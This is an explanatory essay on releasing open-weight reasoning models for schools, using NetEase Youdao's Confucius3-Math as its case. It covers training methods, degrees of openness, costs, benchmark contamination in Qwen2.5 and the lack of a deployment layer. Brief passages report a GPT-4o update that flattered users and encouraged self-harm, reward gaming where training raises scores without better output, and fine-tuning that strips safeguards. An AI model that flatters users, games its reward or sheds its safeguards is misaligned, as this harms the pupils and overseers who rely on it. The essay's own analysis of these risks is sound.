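# Open-weight release of reasoning models for education: the case for openness and its risks

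## What is published when a reasoning model is released

An open-weight release lets anyone download an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Several developers of models for schools release their weights, and some also publish the training recipe. Their case, made in the paper on the Chinese school-mathematics model Confucius3-Math, is that education is too important to depend on systems outsiders cannot inspect, adapt or afford. Critics reply that no developer can recall a released model, that users can remove its safeguards, and that nobody controls the quality of the versions other people make from it. Both arguments depend heavily on what the released files contain.

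### Weights

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It makes this prediction with a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. Training means running text through the network, comparing its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. People don't write the weights by hand and can't read them the way a programmer reads code. The compilers of the European Open Source AI Index, a public ranking of models by openness, call them "the most inscrutable component".

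A set of weights is a large file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two open-weight reasoning models. The larger has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, and the smaller has about 21 billion in roughly 14 gigabytes. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. To run either model, a user also needs the architecture (the layout of the network), the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and some code. Developers normally publish these with the weights.

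### How developers build a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. The model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a strained justification for every line. The reasoning model checked how well a pencil, coffee beans and a candle each fit, then chose the coffee bean. The extra steps take computing time. OpenAI's smaller model writes over 20,000 tokens on average for each problem from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Chains of thought can also be repetitive or irrelevant.

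Pretraining comes first and costs the most. Developers train the network on a huge amount of text for weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is still unpolished as an assistant. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

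Reinforcement learning needs no model answers to copy. The model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure in detail for the Chinese company's reasoning model R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A rule compared each final answer with the known one and added a reward for keeping to the required format. What drives the training is each attempt's score relative to its group:

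$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the text in the right attempts and lowers the probability of the text in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, so this method needs problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

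DeepSeek applied the procedure to a base model without fine-tuning it first. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts grew longer, and late in training the word "wait" became frequent at points where the output returned to an earlier step to check it. But the output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so R1 went through further stages: fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples, reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language, more fine-tuning with writing and other general tasks included, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

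What those rewards cover matters for teaching, because a rule can check the final answer to an equation but not whether a twelve-year-old could follow the steps. DeepSeek's helpfulness score assessed only the closing summary of each response, and the company concedes that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, where training can raise the score without improving the text.

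Developers can pass reasoning ability on to smaller models through distillation, which means fine-tuning a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. DeepSeek did this with R1 and released the students too, including one built on a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

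DeepSeek puts the cost of everything after the base model, for R1-Zero and R1 together, at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That is far less than the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, and the difference is a large part of the practical case for publishing weights. An education ministry or a small company that could never afford to develop a base model may well be able to afford to adapt one.

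### Degrees of release

Developers can publish more or less of this. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes one scale of openness with six steps and another with three. Four steps are enough to show what an outsider gains at each.

| What the developer offers | Run offline | Test | Alter | Trace an answer to training data | Reproduce the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
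| Closed service | No | Text outputs only, from a version that may change | Only as the provider permits, for example through a fine-tuning service | No | No |
| Weights only | Yes | Yes, on a fixed version, including its internal calculations | Yes, including its safeguards | No | No |
| Weights, recipe and code | Yes | As above, and outsiders can examine the training method | Yes, and they can apply the developer's method to other data | No | Only roughly, with substitute data |
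| Fully open | Yes | As above, and they can search the data for test questions | Yes, at any stage, including retraining without some of the data | In principle | In principle, at full cost |

The largest step is from the first row to the second. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles to research on closed models. The provider can change the model without changing its name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Closed services also add hidden instructions and filters, and users cannot separate their effects from the model's own behaviour. Finally, these services return only text, although careful tests often need the probability the model assigned to each possible continuation. Releasing the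 weights removes all three obstacles for anyone with the hardware to run the model.

Released weights let researchers examine a model's probabilities and internal states as well as its outputs. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it says that researchers without the training data and methods can only observe outputs. The paper is right about the causes of a model's behavior, however. Without the training data, nobody can look for the page a wrong date came from or check for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data that inflate the model's test score.

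In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made such checks possible for a family of small models from the chip company AMD, including a reasoning model for mathematics, by releasing the data, code and settings along with the weights. Apertus and K2-V2 are larger attempts at the same thing. Instella has only 3 billion weights, but pretraining it still took 128 processors and more than 4 trillion tokens, so reproducing it would take a well-funded laboratory. A small part of its mathematics data was generated by an open-weight Qwen model whose own training data are undisclosed, so those problems can't be traced back further than that model.

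### The open-source label

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under this definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

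Data information need not include all the data. According to the Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the requirements depend on the data's legal status. Developers must share any data that others may legally pass on. For data that is publicly viewable or on sale, they need only state where to get it, and for data that nobody may share, such as patient records, they need only describe it in detail. The organisation argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. Opponents argue that releasing anything less than all the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the question as still contested.

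A developer may have no right to publish some of the training data most relevant to education, such as licensed textbooks and pupils' written work. Yet a school trying to trace a false statement from the model to its source needs the text itself, and a description of it will not help much.

The definition contains no safety requirements. Volunteers tested existing models against it. OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit groups, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 were among those that failed, because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

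Developers are accused of "open-washing" when they call a release open source to benefit from the term's reputation without meeting its standards. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University examined 45 generative systems in 2024 and found that "open source" was widely used for models that were open-weight at best, according to DataEthics.eu. DeepSeek calls R1 open source in its paper because the model has a permissive licence, although the company withheld the training data.

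Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, applies the charge to education. Jasser asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to create an educational app about major protests in history. The app covered the English Peasants' Revolt, Gandhi's Salt March, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, but no protests from China. A teacher who notices such a gap will want to know whether the events were never in the training data, were removed from it, or were suppressed afterwards. This single trial, run through Moonshot's own app before the weights were released, cannot identify the cause, but the argument does not depend on identifying it. With the weights, outsiders could rule out a filter in the app, but they still could not tell whether a gap in the data was accidental or deliberate.

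The looser use of "open source" is defensible among hobbyists who know what a release leaves out. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that members are well aware of these omissions. They care about usable weights, because they could not retrain a model from scratch anyway. But a head teacher who buys a tutor advertised as open source might reasonably assume that somebody independent has been able to check what went into it.

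### No recall, and no deployment layer

Two facts are central to the dispute over open release. The first is that a developer cannot take back or update a copy on someone else's disk. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can delete a model, which will stop many casual users, but other copies survive. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan,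 Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

Permanence is useful to schools because a model they download and test in August will be the same in June, while a closed provider may change or retire its model during the school year.

A product such as ChatGPT consists of one or more models plus instructions, filters, monitoring and an interface. Whoever downloads a model's weights gets none of these additions. OpenAI called its document on the gpt-oss models a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other organisations would build the systems, and some would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

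Based on its safety tests, DeepSeek rates R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much safer with the layer used in its official service. This layer is a risk control system in which a second model checks the user's question and R1's response against a written list of safety standards. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the second model's instructions, so a supplier to schools could build something similar, but it would first have to realise that the protection was missing and then pay to run it. Any safety score therefore applies only to the combination of model and layer that was tested, and a school needs to ask which combination that was.

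Developers can publish filters along with the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Safeguards that come from training are part of the weights, so they are released with the model. Fine-tuning can undo them, and people have already produced thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards accidentally while training a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change.

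### Why schools are a special setting

The users in a school are minors, who are less able than most adults to tell when an answer is wrong or a conversation has become unsuitable. The school is also responsible for their data, and open weights have a clear advantage in protecting it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) notes that a researcher can run Google's open-weight Gemma without sending anything to Google's servers, and a school can do the same.

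Attendance is compulsory, so a pupil who distrusts the tutor cannot switch to another as an adult would. Errors also reach many pupils at once. If a whole district uses one model and it explains the division of fractions wrongly, several thousand children may learn the wrong method in the same week. The provider of a closed service can correct the error for everyone at once, if it learns of the problem and chooses to act. With downloaded weights, each district or supplier has to find the error itself but can then fix it without asking permission.

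## Confucius3-Math: a low-cost model for Chinese school mathematics

NetEase Youdao, a Beijing company that sells learning services, study devices and AI subscriptions, released Confucius3-Math in June 2025. It is a text-only reasoning model with 14 billion parameters that solves mathematics problems from Chinese primary, middle and high schools. Featherless, a model-hosting company, lists it in *Confucius3-Math* (2025) under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model, alter it and sell products built on it.

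*Confucius3-Math* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training method and names five principles behind it: a narrow subject, low cost, high accuracy, answers that include the working, and openness. Openness and low cost each provide a separate argument for publishing the weights.

### Why Youdao published the model

The argument for openness takes up only two sentences of the paper. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows.

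1. Education is one of the foundations of society and has deep, lasting effects on many people's lives.
2. Something with such effects develops properly only if people from different sectors can scrutinise it and contribute to it.
3. They can do that only if its "key elements and mechanisms" are open.
4. Reasoning models are becoming one of those key elements.
5. So developers should open the models they build for education.

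Most readers will grant the first step. The second does most of the work, and Wu and colleagues assert it without defending it.

The argument from low cost is about inequality between pupils.

1. Pupils' results at school are strongly correlated with their families' economic position.
2. A good language model can offer any pupil part of what a highly qualified teacher offers, and so improve learning.
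3. Good models are expensive, so many pupils in poor regions go without, while pupils who can pay gain an advantage.
4. A model that is both good and cheap would reach the pupils who now go without.
5. So such a model narrows the gap between rich and poor pupils.

The paper relies on a survey for its claim that paying pupils have an advantage. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Embracing AI in Education*, questioned 306 American pupils, of whom 17 had a paid model. Sixteen of the 17 used it at least two or three times a week, and most found it useful. But heavy users are the people most likely to think a subscription worth buying, and the survey collected no grades or test scores, so it is hardly evidence of unequal learning. It does show somewhat unequal use. The difference between types of school was small, with 76.7% of private-school pupils having used a language model, against 71.3% in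 public schools. The difference between the five most technologically advanced states and the rest was larger, at 80.2% against 64.3%, which suggests that price is not the main barrier. Everybody who answered was online, so the survey missed pupils without a connection, whom a cheaper model would not reach either.

The fourth step also has a gap, because a company that runs a cheap model may keep the savings instead of lowering its prices. The open licence helps, since a rival, a charity or a school district can run the same model and charge less. The argument from low cost is therefore stronger for a cheap model with published weights than for a cheap closed one.

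### The base model and the data

Youdao started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model distilled from R1 and built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The team compared four candidates by giving each 150 steps of reinforcement learning. It tracked their rewards and their entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy makes nearly the same attempt every time, which leaves reinforcement learning without different attempts to compare. Youdao's own earlier reasoning model, Confucius-o1-14B, had lower entropy than the Qwen model it came from. The DeepSeek model improved most, and its answers already included the working.

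DeepSeek and the Qwen team had reported that distillation improves small models more than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning anyway, because they wanted a small model that could match or beat much larger ones. They present the result as an alternative to distillation, but their base model was already distilled, so the result is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model a good deal after distillation.

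The team collected about 1.1 million problems from public datasets, mostly in English, and removed:

- the test portions of those datasets and the benchmarks that researchers commonly use;
- machine-written problems and problems without a known answer;
- duplicates, in three passes that looked for identical text, heavily overlapping wording and similar meaning;
- multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can guess, and proofs, which a program cannot easily check.

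About 210,000 problems remained. Youdao added roughly 330,000 Chinese school problems from its own business. Staff had corrected these by hand after automated entry, but the problems still needed cleaning.

### A reward in two steps

The reward system first rejects any attempt that breaks the required format or repeats itself, and gives it no credit even if the answer is correct. The team considered making format one part of a weighted score, but the model learns the format early, after which that part would have no effect. The repetition check has to cover the chain of thought as well as the answer. When the team checked only the answer, repetition appeared in the chain of thought, spread to the answer and caused a collapse that further training could not repair.

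Attempts that pass the filter then receive a score for correctness. For the public problems, whose answers are single expressions, a program called Math-Verify extracts the answer and compares it with the known one. A school problem may have several parts, and its answer may depend on a long description many lines earlier, so Youdao uses another language model as a judge to check the solution steps as well as the final answer.

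DeepSeek's rule-based reward for R1-Zero could not do that. Even so, Youdao's reward does not measure whether a pupil understands the explanation or could solve the next problem alone.

### Three stages of training

The stages differ mainly in context length, the amount of text the model may handle at once. Short attempts take less compute, so the team began with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then raised it to 8,000 and later 16,000.

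| Stage | Context length | Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4K tokens | GRPO with targeted entropy regularization | 4,234 |
| 2 | 8K tokens | DAPO with hardness weighting and recent sample recovery | 5,470 |
| 3 | 16K tokens | As in stage 2 | 3,405 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the group-scoring method DeepSeek used for R1, and DAPO is a later variant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists DAPO's four changes. DAPO discards questions on which every attempt earned the same reward and draws others until the batch is full. It also lets rare but useful tokens gain probability faster, averages the loss over all tokens in a batch so that long answers count fully, and softens the penalty for answers that hit the length limit. For mathematics, the guide recommends the first change above the others.

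**Targeted entropy regularization** addresses answers that mix Chinese and English. Trainers often reward entropy so that a model keeps exploring. Youdao found that high entropy went along with language mixing, probably because the model was swapping in synonyms from the other language. A language constraint in the reward did not help, although DeepSeek had used a language reward for R1. The team instead added a term to the training objective that pulls entropy towards 0.55 from above and below, and the mixing stopped. With natural logarithms, 0.55 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 76% and 24%. After the switch to DAPO, training was stable enough that the team found such controls much less useful.

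**Policy-specific hardness weighting** makes the model learn more from questions that it currently finds hard. ("Policy" is the technical name for the model in training.) A right attempt earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 and a wrong one −1, and $\mu$ is the average reward for the group of attempts at question $q$. Each attempt's score is then

$$A_i = (R_i - \mu)\,D(q), \qquad D(q) = 1.256 - 0.256\,\mu$$

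Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. The average reward is (4 − 12)/16 = −0.5, so $D$ = 1.256 + 0.128 = 1.384. Each right attempt scores 1.5 × 1.384 ≈ +2.08, and each wrong one scores −0.5 × 1.384 ≈ −0.69. If the model gets 12 of 16 right on an easier question, the average is +0.5 and $D$ falls to 1.128. A right attempt then scores about +0.56 and a wrong one about −1.69.

Without the factor $D$, the two questions would have the same total influence on training, since 4 × 1.5 and 12 × 0.5 both equal 6. With it, the harder question has about 23% more. This tilt is mild, and questions that the model solves about half the time still have the most influence, because their groups have the most even mix of right and wrong answers.

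Later research supports giving harder questions more weight, though the timing matters. *Harder Is Better* (2026) also weights questions by how badly the current model does on them. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found in controlled experiments that easier questions helped more early in training and harder ones helped more once progress had levelled off. Youdao used its weighting only in stages 2 and 3, which fits that pattern. But the team published no experiment that isolates the weighting, so its contribution to the final result is unknown.

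**Recent sample recovery** saves work that DAPO would throw away. To fill a batch with questions on which the attempts disagree, DAPO has to generate many spare samples, and Youdao counted three to nine times as many as it needed. The waste grows as a model improves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a version that keeps attempting one question until it has at least one success and one failure. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected number of attempts is

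$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This comes to 3 when the model succeeds half the time and about 20 when it succeeds 95% of the time.

Some of DAPO's spare samples are usable but don't fit in the batch, so Youdao keeps them for the next one. This is slightly wrong in theory because an older version of the model produced them, but the usual statistical correction made little difference when the team tried it. For the same amount of raw data, models trained with these recovered samples scored up to 3 percentage points higher on Youdao's evaluation set. They also did better for the same number of samples used, though the team is unsure why.

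### What it cost

The three stages took 13,109 GPU hours, which would cost $26,218 at $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek also assumed. A single server with eight Nvidia H800 chips could do the work in about 68 days. DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero and R1 is $294,000, about eleven times as much.

The $26,000 does not cover Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5, DeepSeek's training of R1, or the distillation that produced the base model. It also excludes salaries, trials of rejected base models, and the collection of 330,000 school problems. Anyone repeating the training would get the base model free but would have to find other school problems, because Youdao did not publish its own.

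Youdao estimates that running the model costs $0.15 per million tokens. Eight chips at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour and process 106.9 million tokens an hour at full load. If a solution takes 5,000 tokens, a dollar pays for about 1,300 solutions. A school would probably not keep the chips at full load. At one request per second on each chip, the paper's measurements imply a cost of about $0.31 per million tokens, and leaving the server idle overnight would raise it further.

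The team also ran the model on one GeForce RTX 4090D, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Stored at one byte per weight, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on the card. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, is far too large. The card's peak speed was about 620 tokens per second, slower than R1 on a server with eight H800 chips. The paper multiplies this speed by eight to match the number of chips in the server, and compares the resulting 4,956 tokens per second favourably with R1's speed. At 5,000 tokens a solution, one card can produce over 400 solutions an hour, enough for several classes doing homework at once.

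### How well it solves school problems

Wu and colleagues compared the model with its base model and three other open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B (about the same size), and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (more than twice as large). The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Confucius3-Math | Base model | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
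| CK12-MATH (Youdao's school problems) | **96.24** | 82.86 | 94.04 | 93.60 | 92.74 |
| GAOKAO-Bench (university entrance exam) | **98.46** | 86.75 | 93.04 | 94.93 | 93.27 |
| MathBench (school subset) | 95.10 | 88.40 | 96.51 | **96.57** | 89.99 |
| CMATH (primary-school word problems) | **96.13** | 77.41 | 95.90 | 95.95 | 95.81 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | **98.44** | 93.90 | 96.80 | 98.00 | 97.30 |
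| AIME 2024 | **81.15** | 69.70 | 79.30 | 79.50 | 79.80 |
| AIME 2025 | 69.95 | 42.97 | **70.40** | 69.50 | 70.00 |

Both Alibaba models beat Confucius3-Math by more than a point on MathBench. It also did not lead on AIME 2025, where the four leading models scored within a point of each other. It outscored its base model on every benchmark, including by 27 points on AIME 2025.

CK12-MATH matters most to Youdao, which drew its 500 problems from questions users had asked. Confucius3-Math scored 96.24% and R1 scored 92.74%, which means Confucius3-Math got about 19 problems wrong and R1 about 36. A pupil would get a wrong solution roughly once in 27 problems with Youdao's model and once in 14 with R1. A different set of 500 problems could shift each score by a point or so, so the lead over R1 is fairly secure, but the 2.2-point lead over Qwen3-14B is less so.

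The test put Youdao's model at a disadvantage by giving it credit only if both its intermediate steps and its final answer were right, while the other models needed only the right answer. In other ways, the test may have favoured it. The 330,000 training problems and the 500 test problems both came from Youdao's business, so the model had trained on very similar material. The paper describes how the team removed public benchmarks from the training data, but it does not describe any check for overlap between Youdao's own training and test problems. A language model graded the steps during training and again during the evaluation, and the paper does not identify the grader used in either case. If it was the same one, Youdao's model may have learned to produce steps that the grader accepts.

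The public benchmarks are therefore more informative. On the three for school mathematics, Confucius3-Math had a clear lead on the entrance exam and a tiny one on primary-school word problems, but it lost on MathBench. The public benchmarks also have a weakness, since outsiders have found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5, the ancestor of Youdao's base model. From the whole table, I would conclude only that a 14-billion-weight specialist performs about as well on school mathematics as general models of up to 671 billion weights.

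### What Youdao kept back

The release belongs in the "weights, recipe and code" row of the openness scale. Youdao shares more than many developers do but falls short of its own principle. About 61% of the training problems are private, and so is the benchmark on which the company bases its main claim. Youdao advertises the model as aligned with China's national curriculum. Outsiders can test its answers, but they cannot see which solution methods the training problems favoured, or whether rural schools and older textbooks are represented.

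Youdao has understandable reasons for this. Once test questions are public, they tend to end up in other models' training data. The school problems are also a commercial asset. Youdao's AI subscription sales reached nearly 400 million yuan in 2025, according to headlines collected in *网易有道*, a page about the company on the Chinese technology site DoNews. A rival who downloads the weights still lacks the supply of pupils' questions that Youdao can use to train its next model. But the Open Source Initiative's definition requires a detailed description even of data that must stay private, and the paper describes the 330,000 problems in only a few sentences. Youdao could have published a sample of them, or let an outside assessor run the private benchmark.

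The paper does not discuss misuse. NetEase Youdao says more about the limits of *Confucius3-Math* in its model card, where it warns that it did not align or test the model for safety or ethics, that nobody has tested it outside mathematics, and that it sometimes reasons in circles and produces unusable output. The company leaves users to judge whether an answer is appropriate, and in a product for schoolchildren those users are minors.

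The release probably adds little to the risk of serious crime, since the more general base model was already public. However, the model's focus on mathematics does not remove the risk to pupils. *SafeMath* presents a set of 1,900 arithmetic problems that are mathematically sound but set in harmful or disturbing stories, and warns that such problems are especially risky where children are learning. A pupil can also type something that has nothing to do with mathematics. A school that adopted Confucius3-Math would need to build the whole deployment layer itself, and the Confucius3-Math paper, though detailed about training, gives no guidance on how to do so.

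### Importance as a reason for control

People who agree that education is a foundation of society often conclude that someone should control what enters the classroom. Many governments approve textbooks and certify teachers before allowing them in classrooms, because children cannot easily judge the quality of what they are taught and because mistakes have lasting effects. By the same reasoning, an AI tutor should have an accountable publisher and pass an examination before schools use it.

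Both halves of that alternative already have counterparts in AI. The digital arm of China's People's Education Press and the device brand Xiaoyuan launched a learning agent for school textbooks in August 2026, with the publisher putting its name to the product, according to NetEase's *课本没变，学习方式变了* (2026). *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tests models on written papers, interviews and teaching demonstrations from examinations for human teachers, drawn from China's certificate, the American Praxis series and an Indian recruitment exam. The project's premise is that the standards for certifying teachers can show where models are fit to help, and it does not propose replacing teachers.

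Defenders of openness can reply that open models are easier to approve. An examiner can download the model's weights and record their checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The examiner can run any test and publish the results, and a school can use the checksum to confirm that its copy is the version that passed. The provider of a closed service could replace the model after approval without telling anyone.

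This reply is sound but limited. An inspector can read a whole textbook, but a model's weights can't be read that way, and testing covers only a sample of what the model might tell a pupil. Approval also applies to only one file, so an adapted model, which has a different checksum, needs a new examination. This requirement limits the freedom to adapt, which is supposed to be one of the main benefits of openness. A regulator could also require a closed developer to deposit a fixed copy with the examiners, which would give them most of what they need without a public download.

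So the importance of education strongly supports inspection by somebody. To justify public release, Wu and colleagues also need to assume that official examiners will miss problems, because they lack time or share the interests of the government or publisher, and that outsiders will find them. It is plausible that examiners will miss problems, particularly in subjects such as history, where an examiner may approve of an omission. Whether outsiders will find those problems depends on whether they look.

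### Use since release

Few people appear to have downloaded Confucius3-Math. An undated copy of NetEase Youdao's model card shows 17 downloads in a month, compared with more than 3 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The figure excludes copies hosted on other sites, so actual use is probably higher. The card also lists six quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines.

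The most substantial outside work on the model aims to make it faster. *Confucius3-Math-DFlash*, published by a developer with the username noctuashap, is a small companion model for speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. *Confucius3-Math EAGLE3 Draft Head* is a second companion model that uses a different drafting method and was released about 38% of the way through its training. Both depend on access to the weights, and both could make Confucius3-Math cheaper for a school to run. Youdao invited this kind of contribution, but neither release tests whether the model's answers are right.

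All the scores given above for Confucius3-Math come from Youdao. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention the model among open models for schools, as a specialist in mathematical reasoning. Independent testing is difficult partly because tests are scarce. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) found that researchers had published few educational benchmarks for language models of any kind.

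Youdao has since released a successor, Confucius4, which Featherless' *Confucius4* (2026) dates to 19 May 2026. The new model has 27 billion weights, builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and can read diagrams. NetEase Youdao's *Confucius4* reports scores of 81.4% for the new model and 62.6% for Confucius3-Math on 500 hard middle- and high-school problems, some from competitions. The older model therefore fails on more than a third of these problems, ten times its error rate on everyday schoolwork. It still beat the unadapted Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model nearly twice its size, which scored 58.2%. This test set is also private.

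The successor, Confucius4, is also harder to run cheaply. At one byte per weight, its weights alone take up about 27 gigabytes, so without further compression it does not fit on the 24-gigabyte card that Youdao used to demonstrate Confucius3-Math.

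## Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1: what outsiders found in the base models

Confucius3-Math was built on DeepSeek's R1-distilled version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba published its training data, so Youdao could clean its own training problems but could not check the data used in the earlier stages.

Outside researchers have checked these base models for memorised test questions, which would inflate the scores that schools see, and for political censorship, which would distort what pupils read. Their work tests Youdao's claim that openness lets people from different sectors scrutinise educational AI.

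### The January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models under a permissive licence, along with a paper on the training method. It built four of the distilled models on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, according to *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

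DeepSeek did not publish the 800,000 examples or the data behind R1 itself, so outsiders had to infer what they could from the finished models' behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, says the problems used to train R1-Zero came "from unknown sources". *DeepSeek for healthcare* attributes R1's pro-state bias to post-training, the stages after pretraining, and notes that no public document describes that part of the process.

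### A test for memorised questions

Since nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen2.5's training data for test questions, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used an indirect test for contamination:

1. Cut off a benchmark question partway through, for example after 60% of its text.
2. Give the fragment to the model as plain text, without the markers that normally set off a user's message, and let it continue with the most probable token each time.
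3. Check whether the continuation matches the missing text exactly.
4. Check whether it also contains the right answer to the full question.
5. Repeat the test on benchmarks that appeared after the model, and on a model from another family.

One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of the question. It reproduced the rest word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same words with a different question, about divisors. Mathematical skill can't explain how Qwen completed the question, because 2²⁴ can't be inferred from the opening words.

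These are the percentages of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Older than Qwen2.5? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (American school contest) | Yes | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
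| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba specialised for mathematics, also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. On LiveMathBench it scored 2%, about the same as Llama.

Some exact matches are luck, because the end of a mathematics question is often predictable. The test accounts for this with the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which neither model could have seen. When the researchers showed 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 and Llama completed 3. A rate above 50% with two fifths of the text missing is far too high to be luck.

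The likely source is the public web, where code repositories store benchmark problems next to their solutions. Alibaba's own report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). MinervaMath is also older than Qwen2.5, yet the models could complete almost none of it. A benchmark's age is therefore a reason to test for contamination, but not proof of it.

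### Training with random rewards

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, so that a wrong answer was as likely to be rewarded as a right one. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

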